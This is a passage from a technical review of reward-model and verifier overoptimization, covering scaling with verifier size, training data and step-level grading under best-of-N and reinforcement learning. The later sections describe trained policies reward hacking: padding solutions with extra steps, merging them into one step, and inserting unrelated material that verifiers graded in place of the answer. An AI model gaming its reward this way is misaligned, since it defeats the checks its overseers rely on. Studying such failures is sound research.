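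The 4B verifier's gain of 23 problems is harder to put down to luck, but it may not be due to size. Zhang and colleagues describe the comparison as one between untrained models, yet the figures in the 4B column are identical to those they report elsewhere for their trained 4B verifier, which learned from 15,000 worked examples and then 50,000 more by reinforcement learning. The untrained 4B model with the single prompt gained just one problem overall between 64 and 128 samples. It followed a simpler procedure, so its result can't fully stand in for the missing one, but it gives no sign that 4B parameters alone keep the curve rising.

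The same paper contains another, rougher comparison. Zhang and colleagues also tested five existing reward models that score whole solutions, on the same kind of shared pool. Their results on GSM8K, the grade-school problems, were:

| Reward model | N=32 | N=64 | N=128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma, 2B | 77.9% | 75.5% | 73.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama, 8B | 87.5% | 87.3% | 87.6% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 89.5% | 89.6% | 89.8% |
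| Starling, 34B | 88.4% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1, 70B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 91.5% |

The 2B model's accuracy falls by 4.5 points between N=32 and N=128 on a test set of over 1,000 problems. Even if the two accuracies came from separate sets of problems, chance would typically account for less than two points, so this looks like real overoptimization with an onset at or before 64 samples. The 34B model also seems to decline, by 2.1 points, but the 8B, 20B and 70B models don't. On MATH-500, none of the five changed by more than a point over the same range. The models differ in training data and base model as well as size, and they learned mainly from preferences. The smallest model did worst, which fits the idea that size helps. But the 34B model seems to have declined while the much smaller 8B model held steady, which suggests that training can matter more.

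A search for other studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that isolates the effect of a correctness verifier's size at large N. Dorner and colleagues came close when they compared 4B and 32B graders and saw a gap open as the number of samples grew, but they tested only two sizes. Reddy and Karmakar searched over 2,048 programs with a single learned verifier design. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines as many as 33 reward models and judges into one score, so its results apply to the combination.

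*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews how various safety problems change with scale. For reward-model size and overoptimization, it lists only Gao and colleagues' work and a comparison of a 1B model with a 6.9B one. The larger model overoptimized less, but the training methods in that comparison used the policy as its own reward model, so the generator and the verifier both increased in size.

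## How does the amount of training data change the onset?

Gao and colleagues trained all the reward models in their size sweep on the same 90,000 comparisons. In a separate experiment, they kept the reward model at 12M parameters and varied the number of comparisons. With more data, the true score rose higher and overoptimization was milder, under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients a and b, whose ratio sets the position of the peak, changed smoothly as the reward models grew but less regularly as the amount of training data grew. Their sweep is good evidence that more comparisons help, but it doesn't provide a formula for how far the peak moves when the data doubles.

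### A threshold near 2,000 comparisons

The best-of-N experiments covered every combination of reward model size and amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of all sizes barely beat chance, and using them to pick the best of 1,000 answers improved the true score only slightly. Such a reward model has essentially no onset of overoptimization, because choosing by a nearly random score is much like choosing at random. Above 2,000 comparisons, every model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

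The larger models did not need much less data than the smaller ones to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts other results they saw internally, so it may be an artifact of their setup.

Fewer comparisons also mean fewer training updates, so the models with little data might have needed longer training. To check, the team trained some models on 2,000 comparisons for four epochs and others on 8,000 for one epoch, so that both groups received the same number of updates. A model that assigns equal probability to both options in every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693.

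| Training data | Validation loss | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one epoch | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four epochs | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one epoch | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The three extra epochs lowered the loss only 7% as much as the 6,000 new comparisons did. They made no difference to the true score after optimization, while the new comparisons raised it substantially. The team chose these amounts to fall on either side of the threshold, where new data matters most, so the contrast is probably smaller for a model already trained on 90,000 comparisons.

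### Does equal loss mean equal robustness?

Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss hold up equally well under optimization, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. If this is true, developers could improve robustness by increasing either size or data, whichever cost less, and could measure it from validation loss without running a large search.

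The team plotted validation loss against the true score of the best-of-1,000 pick and called the result weak evidence for the hypothesis. It is even weaker evidence about the onset, because the true score at a single N doesn't show where that score peaks.

One reason to doubt the hypothesis is that validation loss averages over ordinary pairs of answers, whereas a heavy search depends on the few answers that score highest. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were almost equally accurate on data like their training data, and found that they disagreed on other data, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. The paper concludes that preference labels do not determine how a reward model will score the unusual answers that optimization produces.

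*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five reward models of the same size on identical data, changing only the random seed, and scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores. Best-of-N then showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, even with a quarter of the training labels flipped. Taking the lowest score helps only when at least one of the five models does not overrate the answer, so the models must have had partly different flaws. A reward model's flaws therefore depend partly on its random seed, and average loss is a poor measure of that effect. The hypothesis could still hold on average over many seeds, and most of the points Gao and colleagues plotted were such averages.

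Even for ordinary accuracy, the exchange rate between size and data varies. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's validation accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted a formula for accuracy with P parameters and D comparisons:

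accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P/10^11) + 0.015·log(D/80,000).

In the formula, doubling the training data affects the onset about twice as much as doubling the verifier's size. The formula describes training on helpfulness comparisons, and results on another set of comparisons looked quite different.

### How much gain can M comparisons support?

Aouad and colleagues give the kind of law that the 2022 data sweep lacked. In their model, every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The training data are the results of M pairwise comparisons. For a new prompt, each response is available with probability p, and a policy must choose one of the available responses while staying within K nats of a base policy that ignores the rewards. The policy's gain is the average true reward of its choices minus μ.

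They prove that the best achievable gain grows as the square root of min(log M, K), up to constant factors. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so extra data can't help a policy that barely moves, and extra optimization can't help one that knows too little. The upper bound is

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The half with K is the σ√(2K) limit on any policy within K nats of the original, and it rests on a standard inequality. For any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q, the average of f under P is at most the KL divergence of P from Q plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. Let P be the optimized policy and Q the base policy, and let f be t times the amount by which the chosen response's reward exceeds μ, for any positive t. The base policy ignores rewards, so the rewards of its choices are normally distributed, and the logarithm comes to at most t²σ²/2.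 The inequality now reads

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing the t that makes the bound tightest gives the limit.

The half with M follows from the fact that M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than an ideal chooser who knows the exact reward of every compared response, picks the best one if its reward is above μ, and otherwise settles for an average response.

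Call this chooser's gain Z. The quantity e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × reward above μ) over the compared responses that are available, because that sum includes the best of them. There are at most 2pM such responses on average, so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms, and using the fact that e^(t × average Z) never exceeds the average of e^(tZ), we get

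t × average Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2.

This is the earlier bound with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same step finishes the proof.

Aouad and colleagues show that a gain of this order is achievable by picking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which uses all M comparisons and gives their complete ranking. The policy then draws about e^K of these responses at random and takes the highest ranked, which is best-of-N with N = e^K. If the labels are noisy, so that the worse response sometimes wins, the gain grows at the same rate but with a smaller constant that depends on the noise.

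### More samples, slightly better answers

Once K passes the limit set by the data, further optimization brings no gain. Taking p = 1 for simplicity, this limit is log √(2M) under the ranking scheme and about log(2M) under the upper bound. Choosing the best of N samples raises K to at most log N nats, so the number of samples worth searching lies between √(2M) and 2M. That number therefore grows as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent between one half and one.

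Consider a 500-fold increase in data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

| | M = 600 | M = 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that M comparisons can fully rank | 35 | 775 |
| Average gain from the best of those | 2.1σ | 3.2σ |
| Most responses that M comparisons can involve | 1,200 | 600,000 |
| Upper bound on the gain | 3.8σ | 5.2σ |

The number of samples worth searching rises 22-fold on the lower estimate and 500-fold on the higher one. The gain rises by only about 50% in the ranking scheme, and the upper bound rises by 37%. Paying for more labels is therefore poor value for someone who wants better answers, but much better value for someone who mainly wants to search more samples without wasting the effort.

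Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, arrive at a power law by a different route, with a smaller exponent. They start from a reward model whose average squared error is ε² on the generator's responses, and compare best-of-N with some good reference policy. Let C be the average factor by which that policy raises the probability of the responses it picks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the good policy by at most

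C/N + ε√N.

The first term shrinks as the search becomes more likely to find a good response, while the second grows as the search reaches rare responses whose scores are badly wrong. The sum is smallest at N = (2C/ε)^(2/3). In many estimation problems, squared error falls in proportion to 1/M. If that holds here, the recommended N grows as the cube root of M, so 500 times the data increases it only about 8 times.

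Their result changes if none of the good policy's responses is very rare for the generator. A modest number of samples then almost surely includes a good response, and the recommended N grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. So theory doesn't determine the exponent, and under the most favorable assumptions about the generator, the recommended N doesn't follow a power law.

Huang and colleagues capture the decline, since they prove that in some cases best-of-N loses about as much as the second term allows. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, by contrast, the true score levels off and never falls. Their proxy score for a response is exactly the average true reward given the comparisons, so the proxy never overrates its picks on average. The limit at log M is where the gains have to stop, but with a real reward model the true score could start to fall before that point.

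### The experiment behind the law

Aouad and colleagues tested their law on real language models. They took 1,000 training prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had a 4B Qwen3 model write responses. Their 70B gold model judged 300 pairs of responses per prompt. They then trained each of their three proxy sizes on ten amounts of data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 responses each.

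For each proxy, they recorded the highest average true score at any N, then fitted the formula a + b√(log M) to these peaks, where a and b are new constants. The formula fit very well. R², the share of the variation between peaks that it accounts for, was 0.992 for the 0.6B proxies, 0.989 for the 1.7B proxies and 0.972 for the 4B proxies. Formulas that grow faster with M fit much worse. For the 0.6B proxies, R² was 0.803 with √M in place of √(log M), and 0.571 with M.

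The square root is harder to establish. For the 0.6B proxies, a formula in plain log M did about as well, reaching 0.990. Over the range from 600 to 300,000, the two curves differ by at most about 4% of the total rise when scaled to agree at both ends. A statistical test on the larger proxies did favor the square root.

Label noise made the two formulas even harder to tell apart. When the team sampled labels with probabilities based on the difference in gold scores, 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. R² for the square-root formula dropped to 0.951 with the 0.6B proxies and 0.963 with the 1.7B proxies, compared with 0.954 and 0.957 for plain log M. We can be fairly confident that the peak rises very slowly with data, but much less confident about the exact formula.

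The tight fit from 600 comparisons upward also makes a threshold near 2,000 unlikely, so the threshold that Gao and colleagues saw may be specific to their models. The newer proxies were larger than most of theirs and came from a more recent model family, which may explain why they needed less data to start learning.

These results concern the height of the peak, but the onset depends on its position, and the paper fits no formula to that. It plots the true score against N only for 0.6B proxies, trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons. The search also stopped at 8,192 samples, so the highest point on a well-trained proxy's curve could just be the last one measured. This is a particular concern with 300,000 comparisons, which by the bounds above might justify anywhere from 775 to 600,000 samples. The prediction that the onset grows as a power of the amount of data is therefore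 untested, though a test would take fairly little work because the curves already exist for the smallest proxies.

The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, from 2 prompts at M=600 to 1,000 at M=300,000. The benefit could therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of labels, and a developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

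The experiment also involved no policy training. Besides best-of-N, the team tried an idealized version of reinforcement learning that gives high-scoring responses more weight, and found the same slow growth. This method only reweights the 8,192 responses already in the pool, so its divergence can't exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats, a limit that doesn't apply to a trained policy. The true score also came from another language model, as in the 2022 experiments.

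### From preferences to correctness

A law in which the gain keeps growing can't describe accuracy for long. If 30% of a generator's solutions to a problem are correct, a policy that writes only correct ones makes each of them 1/0.3 times as likely, which takes a KL divergence of log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats. If only 1% are correct, it takes 4.6 nats. Accuracy can't rise any further after that, however many labels the verifier learned from. More labels can only bring a verifier closer to this ideal, by helping it find correct solutions sooner and rank fewer wrong ones at the top.

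Experiments that vary the number of correctness labels are rare, and they use few samples. *SWE-Lego* (2026) used such labels to train verifiers to judge whether an 8B model's attempts fixed software bugs. A verifier trained on 18,000 attempts picked a successful fix from 16 candidates for 49.6% of the bugs, compared with 47.6% for one trained on 6,000. Its lead grew with the number of candidates. Switching from an 8B verifier to a 30B one made little difference on the same model's attempts, so here the amount of data mattered more than verifier size.

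A widening lead is consistent with a later onset, but it could also appear if both verifiers peaked at the same N, and sixteen candidates are too few to distinguish the two cases.

*HSRM* (2026) varies the amount of training data for a small verifier that uses a language model's internal activations to judge solutions. As the number of training problems from GSM8K rose from 25 to 500, best-of-8 accuracy rose from 83.4% to 86.2%, and the chance that the verifier ranked a correct solution above a wrong one for the same problem rose from 61% to 72%. On MATH-500, best-of-8 accuracy rose less steadily, from 75.5% to 77.8%, as the number of training problems rose from 10 to 125.

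The change in ranking could matter a great deal at larger N. If scores for correct and wrong solutions are both normally distributed, as Yano and colleagues assume, the rise from 61% to 72% means that the gap between the two averages has about doubled relative to the spread of the scores. In their formula, the logarithm of the crossover point is proportional to the square of that gap. If the spreads stayed the same, doubling the gap would therefore move a crossover at 20 samples to 20^4, or 160,000. This extrapolates from eight samples with a crude formula, and additional data could easily change the spreads too. But it suggests that even with a gain of under three points at N=8, the onset of overoptimization might be much later.

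More labels don't always help, even at small N. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) trained a simple probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, on 64 solutions to each of 224 problems. Doubling the number of problems brought no improvement. A probe has few parameters to adjust, so it may learn all it can from that many solutions, while a full language model trained as a verifier could keep improving with more.

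Training on the wrong kind of labels can make a verifier worse at judging correctness. *WorldPM* (2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million preference pairs built from StackExchange votes. As the data grew, models of all sizes got better at spotting deliberately flawed responses. On the harder tests with objectively right answers, such as GPQA's science questions, the 7B model's loss increased, while larger models improved on more of the tests. On crowdsourced chatbot preferences, no model from 1.5B to 72B improved with more data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) similarly found that pooling nearly all the popular public preference datasets did not produce a better reward model than its own curated mixture. A developer buying more labels to delay the onset would benefit from first checking that accuracy on held-out solutions is still rising as data is added.

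## Do verifiers that grade each step hold up longer?

Developers can also give a verifier more training data by labeling more of each solution. Lightman and colleagues trained a process verifier on almost eleven labels per solution, compared with one for an outcome verifier. The step labels show where the first mistake in a solution is, which an outcome verifier has to infer. Lightman and colleagues argue that this matters most on hard problems, because most of a generator's solutions to them contain a mistake and labeling one more as wrong adds little.

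Grading each step could also delay the onset of overoptimization, because a wrong solution gets a top score only if the verifier misses every mistake in it. Suppose a verifier misses 10% of wrong steps, independently. A solution with three wrong steps then gets a top score 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% for a solution with one. A heavy search should therefore tend to find solutions with one plausible mistake.

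In a typical published example that fooled the process verifier, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution's reasoning is fine except that it doesn't account for Bob now having two balls of the color Alice gave him, so it answers 1/6 instead of 1/3.

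### A lead that widened with more samples

In the main comparison, Lightman and colleagues finetuned both verifiers from GPT-4 and tested them on 500 competition problems, with up to N = 1,860 solutions per problem from a single generator. The process verifier beat the outcome verifier and majority voting at every N, and its lead grew as N increased. The outcome verifier did only slightly better than majority voting.

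The process verifier could sometimes find a rare correct solution. The generator solved one trigonometry problem on about 0.1% of its attempts, so about two of the 1,860 solutions would have been correct, and the process verifier ranked a correct one first. This example is hand-picked, but it shows that searching through many solutions can help when the verifier's top choices are reliable.

A widening lead is consistent with a later onset, but Lightman and colleagues don't report a peak for either verifier on the full test set. Their closest evidence of a peak comes from sorting the problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them. On the easiest group, the outcome verifier's accuracy fell slightly as N grew, while the process verifier's did not.

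A decline would plausibly show up first on easy problems, where a small sample already contains plenty of correct solutions and extra samples mostly give the verifier more chances to choose a wrong one. On hard problems, extra samples also make it more likely that there is a correct solution to choose, which can hide the verifier's errors. Average accuracy can therefore keep rising while accuracy on the easy problems falls. However, each group has only about 100 problems, so a few of them could account for a slight decline.

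The process verifier also did better on 234 questions from recent science and math exams. With 100 samples per question, it chose a correct solution for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the outcome verifier and 61.3% for majority voting. On the calculus questions, the outcome verifier scored 11 points lower than majority voting.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two verifiers learned from different solutions. The outcome verifier trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random. The process verifier trained mostly on wrong solutions that an earlier version had scored highly, and only about 14% of its training solutions reached the right answer. Lightman and colleagues tried adding the process verifier's solutions to the outcome verifier's training data, but it didn't help. This makes the choice of solutions a less likely explanation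 for the gap, though still a possible one.

### Step labels and outcome labels on the same solutions

To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with models pretrained on about 200 times less compute. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and used the large process verifier as the labeler in place of people. For each set of solutions, they trained three verifiers:

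- one on step labels, up to the first mistake
- one on a single label, which said whether the large verifier accepted every step
- one on a single label from checking the final answer.

Each verifier's score was its accuracy when choosing among 500 samples per test problem. The verifier trained on step labels scored highest at every amount of training data. With 200 labeled solutions per problem, training on the large verifier's single label for each solution worked noticeably better than training on final-answer labels, which can reward bad reasoning. Part of the usual gap between process and outcome verifiers therefore comes from cleaner labels, and the rest comes from labels that show where the mistake is.

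How much more step labels cost than outcome labels depends on whether there is an answer key. Lightman and colleagues point out that without one, a person has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong, so labeling up to the first mistake costs about the same as judging the whole solution. With an answer key, outcome labels are almost free, so a comparison at equal cost would give the outcome verifier far more solutions to train on. The trends in this experiment suggest that a little process supervision leads to about the same accuracy as a lot of outcome supervision.

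The experiment shows that step labels improve accuracy at N=500, but not how the number of labels affects the onset of overoptimization. Lightman and colleagues varied N only for the verifiers trained on the most data, so we can't compare curves across dataset sizes.

### Training an agent against a process verifier

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3B policy against a 3B process verifier on ALFWorld until the true score fell. ALFWorld is a text game in which a model does household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, by typing up to 30 commands.

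Choudhury labeled each action with the average result of all the complete attempts, or rollouts, in which the policy took that action in the same situation. The verifier learned to predict these averages. The policy then wrote pairs of responses, the verifier ranked them, and an update made the higher-ranked response in each pair more likely. A KL penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from where it started.

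With a verifier trained on 10,000 rollouts, task success reached 82%, then fell to 70%, with the decline starting after about 400 steps. The verifier's score on validation data kept rising, so this is overoptimization in the strict sense. If Choudhury used one of the game's two test sets, which have 134 and 139 tasks, the drop is about 16 tasks. That is probably more than chance, though the result seems to come from a single run.

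Choudhury set out to compare this verifier with one trained on 70,000 rollouts, but doesn't report a peak or a fall for the larger amount. We therefore don't know whether seven times the data would have delayed the decline, made it shallower or prevented it. In one experiment with 70,000 rollouts, two loss functions led to similar success rates.

The main training runs don't settle the question either, because the paper gives their size as 10,000 rollouts in one section and 70,000 in another. Over three rounds of training, success rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. It leveled off within each round, which Choudhury attributes to overoptimization, and rose again after the verifier was retrained on rollouts from the improved policy. The first round reportedly lasted 400 steps, about when the decline began in the other run.

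More rollouts would also make the labels more accurate. When the policy succeeds 65% of the time, an action that appears in only one rollout gets a label close to 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.48. If the action appears in seven rollouts, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.18. A comparison between 10,000 and 70,000 rollouts would therefore combine the effects of seeing more situations and having less noisy labels.

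Another of Choudhury's experiments comes closer to testing the effect of data. In a second run with 10,000 rollouts, success started at 64%, dropped to 32% and then recovered. Choudhury blamed the drop on noise in the verifier and added to its training labels a term estimated from 70,000 rollouts of a separate reference policy. With this term, success rose steadily through step 700 and reached 82%. The extra data may have helped, but the term also changed the verifier to favor actions that improved on the reference policy's usual results.

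The peak also depends on how the policy trains. Choudhury kept the same verifier but started half of the training from situations that an expert policy had visited, and the highest success rate in the first round rose from 73.9% to 82%. A difference that large could easily hide the effect of a better verifier if the rest of the training also changed.

Choudhury also tried to detect the decline by training several verifiers on different parts of the data. All the verifiers' scores kept rising, so the verifiers probably shared the flaw the policy was exploiting. This is less encouraging than the earlier best-of-N result, where taking the lowest score from five reward models prevented overoptimization.

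### Search guided by partial solutions

A process verifier can score unfinished solutions, so developers can use it to guide a search. In the version Yu and colleagues tested, the generator writes eight possible next steps for each partial solution, and the verifier keeps the top eighth of all candidates. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

They tested a 7B process verifier and a 7B outcome-value verifier. The outcome-value verifier learns only from final-answer labels and predicts whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer.

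On GSM8K, search guided by the process verifier had lost its lead over repeated sampling by the 16-sample mark, as described earlier. On MATH, search guided by the outcome-value verifier lost its lead at 4 samples and was about 20 points behind at 32. These comparisons count finished solutions, which favors guided search because it generates about eight times as many steps for each one.

The table gives the lead of guided search over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points of coverage. Level 5 problems are the hardest.

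| Test problems | Outcome-value, 1 sample | Outcome-value, 32 samples | Process, 1 sample | Process, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

At 32 samples, both kinds of search were further behind on level 5 than on level 1, and further still when the training data had no level 5 problems. Search with the process verifier was behind by more in every row, the opposite of what Lightman and colleagues' results would suggest. This may be because Yu and colleagues used a public dataset of automatically generated step labels, which they found to be noisy and incomplete. The two verifiers also worked with different generators, so the comparison is rough. Still, grading each step doesn't make a verifier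 robust if the step labels are poor.

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, so falling behind on coverage doesn't show that the accuracy of the selected solutions has peaked. Yu and colleagues also examined the first pruning step on its own, which is closer to a test of overoptimization. They increased the number of candidates to as many as 256 and measured how often the verifier kept at least one that could still lead to the right answer. With more candidates, more problems had at least one of these, but the verifier's success rate rose only slightly, leveled off or fell. Where it fell, the verifier was overoptimized at that step, regardless of coverage at the end of the search.

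Pruning caused most of the failures. In 77% to 89% of the problems that search with the outcome-value verifier failed to solve, depending on the model and test set, the verifier had discarded every viable partial solution at some step.

Relying less on the ranking helped. Yu and colleagues tried choosing the survivors at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. The verifier learned to predict labels of 0 and 1, so its scores should mostly lie in that range. At the most random setting they tried, a candidate that scored 1 was only about 10% more likely to be chosen than one that scored 0, yet accuracy at the selection step improved by 6 points on MATH and by 11 points on the two sets with unfamiliar difficulty levels. One possible reason is that the top-ranked candidates resemble each other, so they are often all wrong together.

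Yu and colleagues suggest that larger verifiers or more training data might reduce these failures, but they tested neither.

### Why error-detection scores don't locate the onset

Other papers vary the size of a process verifier or the amount of its training data. They mostly report F1 scores on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which the verifier has to find the first wrong step or confirm that there isn't one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one.

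*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained verifiers of three sizes on the same 23,000 problems. Its verifiers write out reasoning and run code before judging each step. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) kept the verifier at 7B and varied the number of training examples. These two papers define an example differently, so the amounts in the table are comparable only within a row.

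| Experiment | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, verifier size | 1.5B: 57.3 | 7B: 75.2 | 32B: 77.6 |
| She and colleagues, training examples | 12,800: 52.6 | 64,000: about 60 | 285,000: 65.2 |
| Pala and colleagues, training examples | 350,000: 65.2 | 400,000: 69.5 | 550,000: 68.8 |

The gains from a larger verifier shrink quickly. Going from 1.5B to 7B added 18 points, while a similar proportional increase to 32B added only 2.4. Averaging eight judgments from the 7B verifier scored higher (80.5) than a single judgment from the 32B verifier.

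The returns to data fell more slowly in She and colleagues' experiment, where the first fivefold increase in data added about 7 points and the next, slightly less than fivefold, added about 5. They then trained the verifier to prefer those of its own analyses that had led to correct judgments, which raised the score to 70.4 without new human labels.

Pala and colleagues first added 50,000 examples from a weaker generator than the one used for the original data, and the score rose a lot. Adding another 150,000 from the same source lowered it slightly. Accuracy in a guided search with eight candidates per step also rose and then fell, from 46.9% to 48.3% to 47.5%. Each figure is an average over six test sets, one with only 30 problems, so a single problem can change it by more than half a point. The final drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the last 150,000 examples helped.

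We can't tell from any of this when overoptimization begins, because F1, like validation loss, averages over ordinary solutions and hardly reflects the rare ones that a heavy search finds. If one in 1,000 solutions had a flaw that earned it a top score, ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions would include only three or four such cases, and they would change F1 by around a tenth of a point.

A verifier's F1 score for detecting errors is a poor guide to how well it selects solutions, even in small searches. She et al. tested existing verifiers on ProcessBench and also used them to choose among eight solutions. Skywork-PRM-7B had a much lower F1 score than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (42.1 versus 73.5), but its best-of-8 accuracy was only one point lower (47.0% versus 48.0%).

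### Flaws in how step scores are combined

A policy can also exploit the formula that turns a process verifier's step judgments into a reward. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) reports several examples from training a 7B policy to solve math problems with rewards from 14B verifiers.

In one formula, 40% of the reward was the share of steps that the verifier marked correct, and the other 60% was its verdict on the whole solution. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. Its solution to one problem had 19 steps early in training and 39 later. If two steps are wrong in each version, the share of correct steps rises from 89% to 95% with no improvement in the reasoning. Even a small increase can matter, because the training method compares each solution with 15 others to the same problem and rescales the differences. When all 16 get the same verdict, their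 rewards differ only in the share of correct steps.

Another formula gave each step a positive or negative reward, divided by the number of steps. The policy learned to put its whole solution into a single step, which could then earn the full step reward.

The same verifier therefore led to opposite behavior under different formulas. A larger verifier wouldn't necessarily fix either problem, since a padded solution would have a higher share of correct steps even if the verifier judged every step perfectly. Rahman and colleagues didn't vary the verifier's size, so this is an inference from the formulas. Lightman and colleagues' method of multiplying the step probabilities favors shorter solutions, so a policy could gain by merging steps.

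A third method, which used the step judgments to decide which parts of a solution to reinforce, also led to padding. Rahman and colleagues found that the verifier missed many mistakes in long solutions. A larger, more capable verifier might catch more of them and so reduce the padding. With a penalty on the number of steps, this method worked best of all, averaging 44.0% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for a reward based only on the final verdict.

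In another comparison, process verifiers, which grade each step, failed sooner than an outcome verifier. All the verifiers started from the same 14B model, and the reward was the verifier's final verdict alone, with no checks on the format of the solution. The policy learned to add unrelated material, which the verifier graded instead of the real answer. It earned perfect scores from the process verifiers within 50 to 100 training steps, while training against the outcome verifier went smoothly until about step 400. In every case, accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

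Here the process verifiers failed much sooner. But once Rahman and colleagues added format checks, a process verifier that explained each judgment produced the best policy, at 41.1%, compared with 34.0% for one without explanations and 33.5% for the outcome verifier. The early failures came from a loophole in what the verifiers were grading, so they are weak evidence about which kind is harder to fool with bad mathematics.

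## Do larger verifiers only postpone the decline, or change its shape?

A later peak is compatible with very different outcomes for someone who keeps searching. Let f(d) be the gain in true score from searching with a small verifier, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and let g(d) be the gain with a larger one. The curve could change in three ways:

- A delay means that g(d) = f(d/c) for some c above 1. The peak is c times further out but no higher, and the fall after it is just as deep.
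- A stretch means that g(d) = h·f(d/c), with c and h both above 1. The peak is further out and h times higher, but the two curves coincide once we rescale both axes.
- A changed end means that no rescaling makes the curves match, because they finish at different levels relative to their peaks. A fall might become a plateau, for example, or disappear.

### Why the fitted laws allow only a stretch

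For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues fitted the formula d(a − b·d), which peaks at d = a/(2b) with a height of a²/(4b). Let u be d divided by its value at the peak. Substituting d = u·a/(2b) gives

true score = (u·a/(2b)) × (a − u·a/2) = (a²/(4b)) × u(2 − u).

As a fraction of its peak, the score is therefore u(2 − u), which contains neither a nor b. The reinforcement learning formula, d(a − b·log d), peaks at D = exp(a/b − 1) with a height of b·D. With d = u·D, log d equals log u + a/b − 1, so

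true score = u·D × (b − b·log u) = b·D × u(1 − log u),

and the fraction is u(1 − log u).

| Distance d, relative to the peak | Best-of-N, share of peak score | Reinforcement learning, share of peak score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | −195% | 0% |

Under these laws, a larger reward model can only stretch the curve. Best-of-N always loses its whole gain at twice the peak's d, or four times the peak's KL divergence. In the earlier illustration with a = 1, the score for the model that peaks at 150 samples would return to its starting value at about 24 million samples, and the score for the model that peaks at 1,400 would do so at about 200 billion.

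The curves share a shape because of the chosen formula, so the common shape is not a separate finding. Each formula has two coefficients, just enough to set the position and height of the peak. The good fit across sizes is some evidence that the real curves have similar shapes, but only up to 60,000 samples, the most that Gao and colleagues drew. At that point, the larger model in the illustration is only 7% below its peak, and a curve that had leveled off there permanently would look much the same. To see a 25% drop, we would need about 22,000 samples with the smaller model and 3.5 million with the larger one.

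For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues also tried a formula with a third coefficient, d(a − b·d^γ). The same substitution turns this into

u(1 + γ − u^γ)/γ.

The three-coefficient formula has the best-of-N shape when γ = 1 and approaches the reinforcement learning shape as γ approaches zero. Fitting γ separately for each verifier size would therefore test whether size does more than stretch the curve. Gao and colleagues report only that the best fits had small values of γ, and they kept the simpler formula. Even the three-coefficient formula falls without limit for any positive b and γ, so it can't describe a plateau.

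The formula also predicts that the curve stretches when developers keep the reward model's size fixed but retrain it as the policy changes. Suppose training consists of k equal rounds with a fresh reward model in each, a and b stay the same, and the distances add up. The score is then d(a − b·log(d/k)), which equals k·f(d/k). The peak is k times higher and occurs at k times the distance, but the score still falls without limit after it.

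### A peak that barely moves

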